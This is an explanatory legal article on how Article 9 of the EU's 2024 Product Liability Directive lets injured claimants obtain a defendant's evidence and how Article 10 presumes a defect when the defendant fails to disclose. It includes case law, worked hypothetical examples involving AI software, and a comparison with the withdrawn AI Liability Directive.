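# Disclosure of evidence under Article 9 of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive

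## The injured person's burden of proof under EU law, 1985 to 2022

Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive) left injured people to find the evidence themselves and had no disclosure rule of its own. It still applies to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. Later products fall under the European Parliament and Council's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) (the 2024 Directive). Article 9 of the 2024 Directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the person suing has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. If the defendant fails to comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product is defective.

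### Liability without fault

The 1985 Directive made manufacturers liable without fault, a principle often called strict liability. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the manufacturer did something wrong, e.g., that it skipped a test or ignored reports of earlier accidents. Under the 1985 Directive, the injured person does not have to prove fault, but must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two (Article 4). According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018), the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed strict liability because any other kind would have created "almost insurmountable difficulties of proof". A manufacturer could also include the cost of liability in its prices.

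A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The test concerns safety, so a kettle that merely fails to boil is a matter for sales law instead. The claimant does not always have to identify the engineering error. The European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), the report that accompanied the evaluation, describes a case in which the front brakes of a well-maintained, two-year-old motorbike seized without warning and threw the rider off. The court did not ask the rider to name a fault in design or manufacture. It was enough that expert evidence showed there must have been a defect in these particular brakes, since other bikes of the same type did not have the problem.

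### Evidence in the manufacturer's hands

A defect is obvious when brakes seize, but other cases depend on information that only the manufacturer has. In a second example from the same report, a driver swerved off the road to avoid an obstacle, the car shook violently, and the airbag sensors registered the shaking as an accident. A side airbag hit the driver in the neck, compressed an artery and caused a stroke. The courts had to decide whether the manufacturer had correctly calculated the risk of a sensor malfunction, and such calculations are recorded in design files and test reports. Two courts rejected the claim, a higher court overturned the result, and the parties then settled.

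A claimant in this position has to hire an expert, usually without knowing which documents exist. Consumer organisations complained to the European Commission that injured people must pay up front to prove their case and know less about the product than the company they are suing.

Machine-learning software adds to the difficulty. An expert with access to the code of conventional software can often trace a wrong output to a wrong instruction. A machine-learning system derives its behaviour from training data and stores it as a very large set of numerical values, which an expert cannot simply read as rules. To show that such a system is unsafe, the expert may need the developer's test results, a working copy of the same version to run on many inputs, and the log of what the system received and did at the time of the accident, all of which the developer usually holds. If the software runs on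 the developer's servers, the injured person does not possess the product, and an update may since have replaced the version that caused the harm. The preamble to the 2024 Directive gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity and mentions causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

### Why claims failed between 2000 and 2016

The 2018 evaluation, the first full assessment of the 1985 Directive, relied on a study by the consultancy Technopolis. A network of lawyers in the then 28 member states searched public and commercial databases for product liability cases decided between 2000 and 2016. They found 798 claims, of which injured people won 476, or about 60%. The most common reason for rejecting a claim was failure to prove the defect (102 claims, or 32% of rejections), followed by failure to prove the link between defect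 and damage (67 claims, or 21%). Manufacturers' defences accounted for about a tenth of rejections. The most contested defence, that the state of science at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, decided only 12 cases.

These figures are rough. The main French databases do not list first-instance decisions, some commercial databases in other countries report only a selection of cases, and out-of-court settlements were mostly confidential. The European Commission assumed that the real number of claims was higher than the total. Surveys added little information, as the contractor sent a targeted questionnaire to more than 400 stakeholders and received 26 complete replies.

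When courts rejected claims because no defect was proven, the published figures also do not separate safe products from dangerous ones whose flaws the claimants could not document. The figures leave out almost everyone who could not afford an expert and never sued. The combined 53% therefore shows where claims failed, but does not measure how many injured people lost cases they should have won. The study found only one case on digital products, in Bulgaria, in which the owner of a failed external hard disk claimed about €800 for lost data but could not prove that the data had been on the disk.

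Industry was broadly content with the 1985 Directive. In earlier consultations, manufacturers and insurers had warned that looser rules on proof would bring more claims over minor damage, and 68% of respondents to the 2017 public consultation thought the law struck a fair balance. The European Commission called proof of the causal link the "most difficult stepping stone" to compensation, but added that the requirement "cannot be set aside". If the burden of proof was to stay with the injured person, the remaining option was to make it easier to meet.

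### Three rulings of the Court of Justice

National courts and parliaments had already begun to do this, and the EU's Court of Justice, which answers national courts' questions about EU law, had to decide how far they could go.

*Novo Nordisk Pharma GmbH gegen S* (2014), European Court of Justice case C-310/13, concerned a woman with diabetes who had used Levemir, a medicine made by Novo Nordisk, from 2004 to June 2006. She lost fatty tissue under the skin around the injection sites and sued in Berlin for information about this side effect, though not yet for compensation. Since 2002, German medicines law had let patients demand what a company knew about a medicine's effects, side effects and interactions, including suspected cases, if they could point to facts suggesting that the medicine had caused their harm. The right did not apply where a statutory duty of secrecy or an overriding interest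 in secrecy stood in the way. She won twice, and Novo Nordisk appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the European Court of Justice whether the 1985 Directive allowed such a right.

The Court of Justice held that the 1985 Directive did not regulate access to information, so national law could give patients a right to it. Such a right could help a patient gather evidence, but it did not reverse the burden of proof or alter the manufacturer's defences. It served only to correct a considerable imbalance in what the two sides knew. The ruling did not itself create a right to information, and the German provision covered only medicines, so it did not help people injured by other products, such as cars or computer programs.

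In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13, decided in 2015 together with C-504/13), a pacemaker manufacturer had told doctors that a sealing component might gradually degrade and drain the battery early, and it offered free replacements. Two patients had their pacemakers replaced, and their health insurer sued for the cost of the operations. Because nobody had examined the old devices before they were destroyed, the insurer could not show that either was faulty, only that they belonged to a series with a much higher risk of failure, which the law firm Michelmores puts at 17 to 20 times the normal rate.

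The Court found this sufficient. Where products of the same group or production series have a potential defect, a national court may treat every one of them as defective without proof that the individual item has the defect. *Don't skip a beat*, a legal commentary, explains that the Court relied on the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices. According to the European Court of Justice's press release (2015), the manufacturer also had to pay for replacement where this was necessary to restore the safety that a patient is entitled to expect. The reasoning about shared defects arguably fits software well, since every copy of a given version contains the same code. But the insurer had an advantage that many claimants lack, because the manufacturer had announced the problem itself. Without such a notice, a claimant must first find out how other units performed, and that information is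 again in the manufacturer's files.

The third case, *N. W. and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017), concerned a Frenchman who received three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. He fell ill in August 1999, was later diagnosed with multiple sclerosis and died in 2011. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and the disease. French case law nevertheless allowed a judge to infer both defect and causation from circumstances such as the short interval between vaccination and illness, the lack of a family history of the disease and other reported cases.

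The Court accepted this method. A judge could rely on "serious, specific and consistent evidence" even without conclusive scientific evidence, provided that a defect was the most plausible explanation for the harm and that the judge properly considered the manufacturer's counter-evidence. But national law could not require the judge to find causation whenever certain listed facts were present, because that would have shifted the burden of proof to the manufacturer, contrary to Article 4 of the 1985 Directive. A binding presumption like those now in Article 10 of the 2024 Directive therefore arguably needed EU legislation.

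### Disclosure before the 2024 Directive

None of the three rulings gave injured people a general right to see the manufacturer's documents. Their access depended on national procedure, which differs sharply between legal traditions. In common-law systems, chiefly Ireland and Cyprus within the EU, each side may have to search its own files and hand over relevant documents, including those that damage its case. England and the United States follow the same approach, and American discovery is the broadest.

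Most member states belong to the civil-law tradition, in which each party is expected to prove its case mainly with its own evidence. Under section 142 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, for instance, a court may order a party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, but German courts reject requests meant to find out whether there is a case at all. This works tolerably when the document is a contract that both sides have signed, but does little for a claimant who does not know which tests a manufacturer ran or what the reports are called. Civil-law systems restrict disclosure because broad disclosure is expensive, exposes confidential material and can let a claimant with a weak case force a settlement.

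The EU had twice intervened in areas where the defendant typically held the decisive evidence. Article 6 of Directive 2004/48, on the enforcement of intellectual property rights, allowed courts to order the opposing party to present evidence under its control. The applicant had to support its claim with reasonably available evidence and specify the evidence it wanted, and the court had to protect confidential information. For infringements on a commercial scale, the order could extend to banking, financial and commercial documents.

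Article 5 of Directive 2014/104, on damages for breaches of competition law, went further. Cartels operate in secret, so their victims can seldom name the documents that would prove the overcharge. A claimant therefore only had to present reasonably available facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility" of the claim, and could then request categories of evidence, defined as precisely and narrowly as possible. Courts could order disclosure from third parties as well as the defendant, but had to keep it proportionate. Member states also had to let courts penalise a party that refused to comply, including by treating the disputed point as proven. Article 9 of the 2024 Directive repeats the plausibility wording almost verbatim. Until then, EU law gave people injured by defective products no comparable way to obtain evidence from the other side.

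### The scope of the 2024 Directive

Article 9 applies only to claims under the 2024 Directive, so its reach depends on what counts as a product, who can be sued and which losses qualify.

The 1985 definition of a product covered movable goods and electricity and did not mention software. The 2024 directive expressly includes software, however it is supplied, so a program on a device, a cloud service and an AI system accessed over the internet are all products. The provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the content of an e-book and bare source code are excluded. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is also excluded. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Software supplied for a price is covered, as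 is software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The basic test of defectiveness has changed little, although a product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release and the cybersecurity requirements that apply to it. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The preamble now includes the *Boston Scientific* rule on production series.

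The 2024 Directive calls the businesses that can be liable "economic operators". The injured person can sue the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component and, if that manufacturer is based outside the EU, also the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither of these is in the EU, the injured person can sue a fulfilment service provider, which is a firm that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. A distributor is liable only if no such business in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails, within a month of a request, to name one or to name its own supplier. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that present a product in a way that leads an average consumer to think they are the seller. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the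 market also counts as a manufacturer.

Only damage suffered by natural persons can be compensated, although an insurer that has paid out may take over their claim. The revised directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It removes the 1985 threshold of €500 for property damage. Pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not sufficient grounds for a claim by themselves, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased credit-scoring program has to rely on other laws.

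### The proposals of September 2022

The European Commission proposed the 2024 Directive, as COM(2022) 495, on 28 September 2022. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) listed shortcomings of the old law, including the burden of proof and uncertainty about how decades-old definitions applied to software and smart devices. On the same day the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, COM(2022) 496, which was meant for fault-based claims over harm involving AI and had its own disclosure rule in Article 3.

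## What Article 9 requires and what follows a failure to disclose, as adopted in 2024

Article 8 of the Commission's 2022 proposal let national courts order a defendant to disclose evidence. The European Parliament and Council renumbered it Article 9 and replaced the court's power with a duty on the defendant to disclose. They also gave defendants a right to evidence from the claimant, allowed courts to require that evidence be presented in an understandable way, and extended the protection of trade secrets beyond the end of the proceedings.

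### A pending and plausible claim

Article 9 applies only once someone has brought a claim for compensation before a national court, either for themselves or on behalf of several injured people. A person who suspects that a product harmed them cannot use Article 9 to find out whether to sue. National law may let them seek disclosure before suing, because Article 9(7) does not affect national rules on pre-trial disclosure.

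In an expert opinion for the German parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Wagner (2026) sees little practical need for a right to disclosure before a lawsuit. A manufacturer that expects to disclose its evidence at trial has a reason to show it beforehand, because this may deter a hopeless claim. The argument is weaker where the evidence favours the injured person, who then has to pay for a lawsuit before seeing any of it.

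The claimant must next present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The 2024 Directive does not define this threshold. It must be lower than the standard for winning the case, since a claimant who could already prove the defect would hardly need the defendant's documents. But a bare allegation is not enough, because Article 9(1) requires evidence as well as facts.

In *Offenlegung und Geheimnisschutz*, an article in a German journal on motor-industry law, Egner and Matheis (2025) look to the 2014 directive on cartel damages for guidance. In April 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, on the German version of that rule, that a claimant needs concrete indications that create a certain degree of probability, but that the claim does not have to be more likely than not. Egner and Matheis expect courts to apply the same standard to product liability. The shared wording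 supports them, but a German judgment on cartel law does not bind courts in other member states. The cartel rule also requires only reasonably available evidence, a limit that Article 9 does not include. A strict court could therefore expect an injured person to commission an expert report first, which would bring back part of the problem disclosure is meant to solve.

### The request and its limits

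The claimant can ask for relevant evidence that is at the defendant's disposal. According to recital 42, this includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties by themselves. A manufacturer with thousands of support messages in a database may have to extract those that report the same fault. The wording does not extend to new experiments, so a defendant arguably does not have to run new tests. As Egner and Matheis note, the Court of Justice recognised a similar duty for cartel cases in *PACCAR* (2022), but had to derive it from a directive that did not expressly mention it.

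National law determines how precisely the claimant must describe the evidence. Recital 43 lists this among the matters the 2024 Directive does not regulate, along with pre-trial disclosure, disclosure by third parties, actions that only ask a court to declare a legal position, and sanctions for non-compliance. The same loosely worded request could therefore succeed in one member state and fail in another.

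Article 9(3) limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and Article 9(4) requires courts to consider the legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including third parties. According to recital 42, the aim is to avoid non-specific searches for irrelevant information and to protect confidential material, such as communications under legal professional privilege. Egner and Matheis regard this test as an important corrective to the low plausibility threshold. They cite a 2020 cartel case in which a Munich court held that a defendant has to hand over only what the claimant lacks because of a structural imbalance in information. Under that approach, a claimant could not demand a manual or safety notice that is freely available online.

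A trade secret is secret, commercially valuable information that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. For a software company, this may include source code, training methods and internal test results. Courts can order disclosure of such material under Article 9, but Article 9(5) lets them take measures to keep it confidential during and after the case, at a party's reasoned request or on their own initiative. Recital 45 mentions restricting documents and hearings to a small number of people and releasing only redacted versions. In a 2021 cartel case, a Munich court went further and required the parties to name everyone with access and to delete the confidential data once the case was over. A main point of dispute over the national laws is whether such measures are sufficient.

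Under Article 9(6), a court can require a party to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable manner if the cost and effort are proportionate. A company might have to supply a key to the abbreviations in a server log, or a table of the entries for the relevant hour. *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive*, a paper on the website of the International Association of Defense Counsel, objects that manufacturers may find it hard to simplify technical information without distorting it. This concern is fair for the internal values of a machine-learning model but less so for a log or a test report, and a court can also ask for the original.

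The 2024 Directive does not specify who pays for this work. Egner and Matheis argue that the claimant should reimburse the defendant's necessary expenses and perhaps pay an advance, because the threshold for disclosure is low and the defendant may have to compile new documents. German cartel law already provides for reimbursement, although some scholars seriously doubt that the rule is compatible with EU law. An advance would be a considerable obstacle for an injured person who has just paid a lawyer and an expert.

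### The defendant's own right to evidence

Under Article 9(2), a defendant can also request evidence if it shows, with facts and evidence, that it needs the material to counter the claim. It might ask for the damaged device or medical records. The same limits of necessity and proportionality apply.

If the claimant refuses to disclose evidence, no presumption follows. In another expert opinion for the German parliament, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Schmidt-Kessel (2026) concludes that courts must fill this gap with the general EU law principles of effectiveness and equivalence. These principles bar national procedure from making EU rights practically impossible to exercise and from treating them less favourably than similar national rights. The imbalance between the parties is arguably smaller than it looks,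 since the claimant still bears the burden of proof and a judge may draw conclusions from a refusal where national law allows it.

### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10(1) leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, as the 1985 directive did, and national law still determines the standard of proof. The rest of Article 10 eases this burden with rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court must accept unless the other side disproves them.

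| Provision | What the claimant has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9(1) | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule whose purpose is to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
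| Article 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Article 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Defect, causal link or both |

If a defendant withholds evidence, the court presumes only the defect, and the claimant must still prove the damage and its cause. Schmidt-Kessel notes that the German bill has no express presumption of causation for this situation, and suggests that the claimant can use the rule on excessive difficulty in Article 10(4) instead. That result is sensible, but Article 10(4) applies "despite the disclosure of evidence", which seems to presuppose that the defendant did disclose. Even so, a court will probably not let a defendant benefit from its own refusal. The rule on typical damage may also be hard to apply. If the court presumes a defect only because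 documents are missing, it may not know what the defect is, and can then hardly say which damage is typical of it.

The presumption of defectiveness for a breach of safety rules does not depend on disclosure, although disclosed documents may reveal the breach. Recital 46 expressly applies the presumption to products that lack the legally required means of logging their own operation. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, requires such logging for high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to its stricter duties. Wagner finds a contradiction between two articles of the Directive. Under Article 7, a product without the safety that the law requires is defective, whereas under Article 10(2)(b) the same breach only leads to a presumption that it is. Schmidt-Kessel concludes that rebutting the presumption will hardly help a manufacturer, because the breach already makes the product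 defective. Wagner expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the contradiction.

Recital 46 gives a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use as an example of an obvious malfunction. Rimkutė (2025), in *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, adds an autonomous cleaning robot that suddenly accelerates and injures its user, who would not have to locate the error in the control software. Rimkutė's example of typical damage is a crash by a drone known to have unstable navigation. Once the defect is clear, the owner of the damaged property needs no further evidence that the defect caused the crash.

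Claims over machine learning are likely to depend most on the rule on excessive difficulty. Courts decide case by case whether the difficulty is excessive, and under recital 48 they should consider the complexity of the product, the technology, the data and the causal link. The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. Someone harmed by an AI system does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish.

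The claimant must then show that a defect or a causal link is likely. For causation, Schmidt-Kessel, citing earlier work by Wagner, takes this to mean a probability of more than 50%. That threshold would be a real reduction in the standard of proof in countries where judges normally demand near-certainty, but it would change very little in Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already the balance of probabilities. The European Parliament and Council also removed the 2022 proposal's requirement that the claimant first demonstrate that the product contributed to the damage.

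Defence lawyers object that a company can face this presumption even if it has disclosed everything, and *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive* calls the result a significant shift of power towards claimants. This describes Article 10(4) correctly, but the claimant must still establish likelihood, and the defendant can contest both that likelihood and the alleged difficulty.

Article 10(5) allows the defendant to rebut every presumption. As Rimkutė explains, a judge still in doubt at the end of the proceedings must decide against the party that bears the burden of proof, which is now the defendant. A defendant can also rely on the separate exemptions in Article 11, including the state-of-science defence.

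### An invented example: the insulin app

In this invented case, Anna, who has diabetes, uses an AI app that calculates insulin doses from her glucose readings and meals. The manufacturer placed the app on the EU market in 2027. The day after an update, the app recommends 30 units when the correct dose is 10. Anna states that she injected the full 30 units. She loses consciousness and spends four days in hospital.

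The manufacturer may first argue that a recommendation is information and therefore not a product. Wagner takes this view of grossly incorrect medical advice from a chatbot, relying on recital 13 and on the Court of Justice's ruling in *Krone-Verlag* (C-65/20), which concerned incorrect information in a newspaper. But recital 13 also covers software that causes damage "through its execution", and an app that calculates a dose from measurements does more than convey text. Anna therefore has a stronger case than someone who followed a general chatbot's advice, although a court could still disagree.

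To make her claim plausible, Anna presents her hospital records, a doctor's calculation of the correct dose and screenshots from before and after the update. She asks for all the app's source code and training data. The court considers this disproportionate because most of the code has nothing to do with dosing and the training data contain other patients' health records. It narrows the request to the logs from that day, the test records for the update and any complaints about similar recommendations. The manufacturer must compile the complaints from its support database, with names removed, and explain the abbreviations in the logs. Anna, her lawyer and her expert may read the test records but may not use them outside the case.

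If the manufacturer hands over the logs and complaints but withholds the test records, the court presumes that the app is defective. Anna still has to prove her injury and the causal link. She has the hospital records for the injury. For the causal link, the logs confirm that the app recommended 30 units, and dangerously low blood sugar is a typical consequence of too much insulin. If the court accepts that the excessive recommendation is the defect, it can presume the causal link under Article 10(3).

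If the manufacturer discloses everything but neither side's expert can explain why the model tripled the dose, the presumption for non-disclosure is unavailable, so Anna argues instead that proof is excessively difficult. Her expert shows that, for the same readings and meal, the old version recommends 10 units and the new version 30. The complaints show that eleven other users noticed sudden jumps after the update. This should be enough to make a defect likely. Anna could also argue that the app obviously malfunctioned, but the manufacturer would reply that a wrong number on a screen is less obvious than an exploding bottle, because only someone who knows the correct dose can recognise it.

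The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption of a defect. It might prove that Anna entered three times the actual amount of carbohydrate and that the app questioned the entry and asked her to confirm it. The app's query matters because foreseeable use includes mistakes that users predictably make when they are not concentrating. Alternatively, the manufacturer could dispute causation. Suppose it requests the data stored in Anna's insulin pen under Article 9(2), and the data show that she injected only 10 units. The claim then fails even if the app is defective, because the app's recommendation did not cause her collapse. The manufacturer could not escape liability by arguing that the defect arose only with the update, because Article 11(2) excludes this defence for software within its control.

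### Does the presumption require a court order?

Article 9(1) requires the defendant to disclose evidence at the claimant's request and does not mention a court order. The 2022 proposal had referred to orders, but the European Parliament and Council removed the reference, and Egner and Matheis stress that the duty now applies from the outset. On a strict reading, a company that ignores a justified request therefore immediately risks the presumption that its product is defective.

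But how much a defendant must disclose depends on necessity, proportionality and secrecy, which courts assess under Article 9(4). Until a court has ruled, a defendant cannot know exactly what it has to hand over. Rimkutė accordingly describes the presumption as the response to a defendant that refuses to comply with a court order, and the German bill that Schmidt-Kessel assessed requires such an order. Requiring an order seems fairer, and it disadvantages claimants little as long as courts decide quickly. It carries some legal risk because of maximum harmonisation, the rule that national law may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive unless the directive allows it. If the Court of Justice held that a request is enough, national laws that require an order would give claimants less protection than the directive does.

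### Partial, late and impossible disclosure

Article 10(2)(a) does not distinguish between a defendant that discloses nothing and one that leaves out a single document. Read literally, one relevant omission triggers the presumption. This makes sense when the missing document is central, like the test records in Anna's case, because a company could otherwise hide the omission among a large number of harmless files. The presumption would be excessive for a document of marginal relevance, but a court could avoid it by finding that disclosure of that document was not necessary.

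The 2024 Directive also sets no deadline for disclosure. A court might accept late disclosure because the claimant now has the evidence, or maintain the presumption because the claimant's expert no longer has time to examine it. National procedural rules will probably decide most such cases. Egner and Matheis advise against additional sanctions, arguing that the risk of losing through the presumption already puts enough pressure on companies. Without other sanctions, however, a court dealing with a defendant who is merely slow would face an awkward choice between presuming a defect and doing nothing.

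Deleted records are harder to deal with. Evidence that no longer exists is not at the defendant's disposal, so on the wording of Article 9(1) the defendant has not failed to disclose anything. A company with a short retention period could then be better off than one that keeps its logs and has to produce them. However, recital 46 describes the presumption as an incentive to comply, and a defendant that deletes files after receiving a claim plainly defeats that purpose. If the law required the logs, the claimant may be able to rely on the breach of a safety rule, although recital 46 refers to products without the means to log, which is a different case from a product that logged properly before someone erased the data. The claimant may also invoke excessive difficulty or national rules on the destruction of evidence.

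A similar problem arises when the claimant sues an importer that never had the developer's design files or test records. If "at the defendant's disposal" means actual possession, the importer has nothing to disclose and faces no presumption, so importers would benefit from knowing as little as possible about what they sell. If the phrase also covers documents that the importer has a contractual right to obtain, the importer must at least ask for them. This broader reading helps the claimant only when the importer's contract includes such a right.

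National law could close the gap by extending disclosure to third parties such as the developer. Wagner doubts that member states may do this, because the Directive pursues maximum harmonisation and Article 9(7) mentions only pre-trial disclosure. Recital 43 supports the opposite view, since it expressly places third-party disclosure outside the matters the 2024 Directive regulates. Egner and Matheis consider such an extension possible but advise the German legislature against it.

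The claimant can avoid part of this dispute by suing the developer together with the importer, because a manufacturer outside the EU remains liable alongside its importer. The developer's files are then at a defendant's disposal. If the developer ignores the proceedings, the court can presume against it that the product is defective, but Article 10 does not specify whether that presumption also applies to an importer that has disclosed everything it had.

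## Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have covered claims outside product liability law for harm that someone causes intentionally or negligently through an AI system, for example when a hospital ignores the instructions for a diagnostic program. National law would have continued to define fault and determine which losses qualify for compensation. The directive would only have made such claims easier to prove, through a disclosure rule in Article 3 and a presumption about causation in Article 4.

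### How Article 3 would have worked

In this invented example, a bank's credit-scoring program automatically rejects Maria's loan application, and she suspects that it gives lower scores to people of her ethnic origin. The AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, so Article 3 would have applied.

Maria has not sued anyone yet. The proposal called a person or company in this position a "potential claimant" and would have allowed them to seek evidence before suing. She would first have had to request it from whoever held it, which could be the provider of the program, a business that had taken on the provider's duties (for instance by selling the program under its own name), or the professional user, here the bank. She could have gone to court for it only if they refused. Under recital 17, a refusal at this stage would not have led to any presumption against the company.

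In court, Maria would have had to present facts and evidence that made a claim plausible, such as proof that the bank had lent to other applicants with the same income and debts. The court could then have ordered the disclosure of necessary and proportionate evidence. Recital 20 gives the example of disclosing only the parts of a data set needed to prove a breach of the AI Act. Maria might therefore have received the provider's tests for ethnic bias, but not all its training data. The court could have protected trade secrets, and the company could have challenged the order.

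Once they had sued, claimants could also have obtained evidence from a provider or user that was not a defendant, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. Article 3(3) would have let only claimants ask the court to order the preservation of evidence. Someone still considering a lawsuit could have requested evidence but, unless national law helped, could not have stopped a company from deleting it in the meantime.

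If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, Article 3(5) would have required the court to presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if a provider withheld its bias tests, the court would have presumed that the training data fell short of the AI Act's quality requirements, unless the provider rebutted the presumption. This rule applied only to defendants in a claim for damages, so a company that disobeyed an order before the lawsuit, or as a third party, would have faced only the penalties available under national law.

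Maria would still have had to connect the breach to her loss, which Article 4 divided into two steps. The court would have presumed that the breach led to the program's output if this was reasonably likely in the circumstances. Maria would have had to prove that the output caused the damage, for instance by making her borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that she could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the first step herself. The European Commission expected this exception to encourage companies to disclose evidence.

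The proposal would not have helped Maria if a loan officer had assessed her application and used the score only as advice. Recital 15 excluded such cases because the damage could be traced to a human decision. Many banks and employers keep a person involved in decisions, so Article 3 would arguably have covered far fewer cases than the AI Act's list of high-risk uses suggests.

### Comparison with Article 9

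| | Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive | Article 9 of the 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Fault-based, under national law | Liability for a defective product, without fault |
| Injured party | People, companies and other bodies | Natural persons |
| Timing | Before or during a lawsuit | During a lawsuit |
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems | All products, including commercial software |
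| Who discloses | Providers and professional users, including third parties | The defendant; also the claimant, at the defendant's request |
| Preservation of evidence | By court order, once a claim is pending | No rule |
| Presumption after non-compliance | Breach of a duty of care | Defect |

The two directives would have complemented each other. If an AI-controlled infusion pump had given a patient an overdose, the patient could have sued the manufacturer for a defective pump and the hospital for using it carelessly, with a right to evidence under Article 9 in the first claim and Article 3 in the second. Article 3 would also have helped a patient who did not yet know whether the manufacturer or the hospital was to blame.

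Article 9 covers a wider range of products than Article 3 would have. If an ordinary photo app deletes a family's pictures, the family can use Article 9 even if the app contains no AI, whereas Article 3 would not have applied. The European Commission had limited Article 3 to high-risk AI systems because the AI Act already required their operators to keep records, and it did not want to impose similar record-keeping on everyone else. Article 9 largely avoids this problem because it covers only evidence already at the defendant's disposal.

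### Claims left to national law

Without Article 3, people who sue over discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss depend mainly on national law for access to evidence. So do companies harmed by someone else's AI system, and anyone suing a bank, employer or public authority that uses AI but does not make or sell it. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026 that fault-based claims over AI now depend on national tort law, the general law on compensation for wrongful harm.

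The withdrawal left claimants without a common minimum standard for obtaining evidence about high-risk AI systems. It did not remove any right to compensation, because the proposal would not have created one. German law, for instance, generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by ordinary negligence, and Article 3 would not have changed that.

Other EU laws give Maria some help. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, she can ask the bank for her personal data and for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision. The bank's answer may reveal which factors lowered her score, but the Regulation does not entitle her to the provider's bias tests. EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but such facts are hard to find without information about how the program treats other applicants.

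### AI Act records as evidence

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep records that could be very useful in a product liability case. Under Article 11, a provider must draw up technical documentation before placing the system on the market. The documentation covers the system's design, training data, tests and their results, and risk management measures, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that an expert can later reconstruct what happened.

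The AI Act does not give injured people a right to see these records, as the European Commission acknowledged in recital 16 of its proposal for the AI Liability Directive. A claimant can request them under Article 9 if the defendant has them. The test results may show that a manufacturer knew about a weakness, and the logs may show whether that weakness contributed to the accident.

Logs are less certain to be available, because providers and professional users must normally keep those under their control for at least six months, whereas an injured person generally has three years to sue under the 2024 Directive. The logs may also be held by a hospital that uses the system. The hospital is not normally an economic operator, so the patient cannot sue it under the 2024 Directive or use Article 9 to obtain its logs. Article 3 would have allowed a court to order the hospital to disclose them.

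In July 2026 the EU postponed these record-keeping duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk duties in Chapter III, which include documentation and logging, now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure (Annex III of the AI Act)
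- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices (Annex I)

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

The 2024 Directive applies to new products from 9 December 2026, almost a year before the relevant AI Act duties apply to stand-alone systems and almost 20 months before they apply to AI in regulated products. Until those duties apply, claimants can still use Article 9 to request any records that a company has. But if the company did not log the system's operation, it has no logs to disclose, and the claimant cannot rely on a breach of those duties to establish a presumption of defect.

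The gap may be permanent for some systems. Article 111(2) of the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the 2026 amendments also clarified the scope of this grace period. A medical AI system launched in 2027 and never significantly redesigned could therefore remain outside the Act's logging duty for as long as it is in use.

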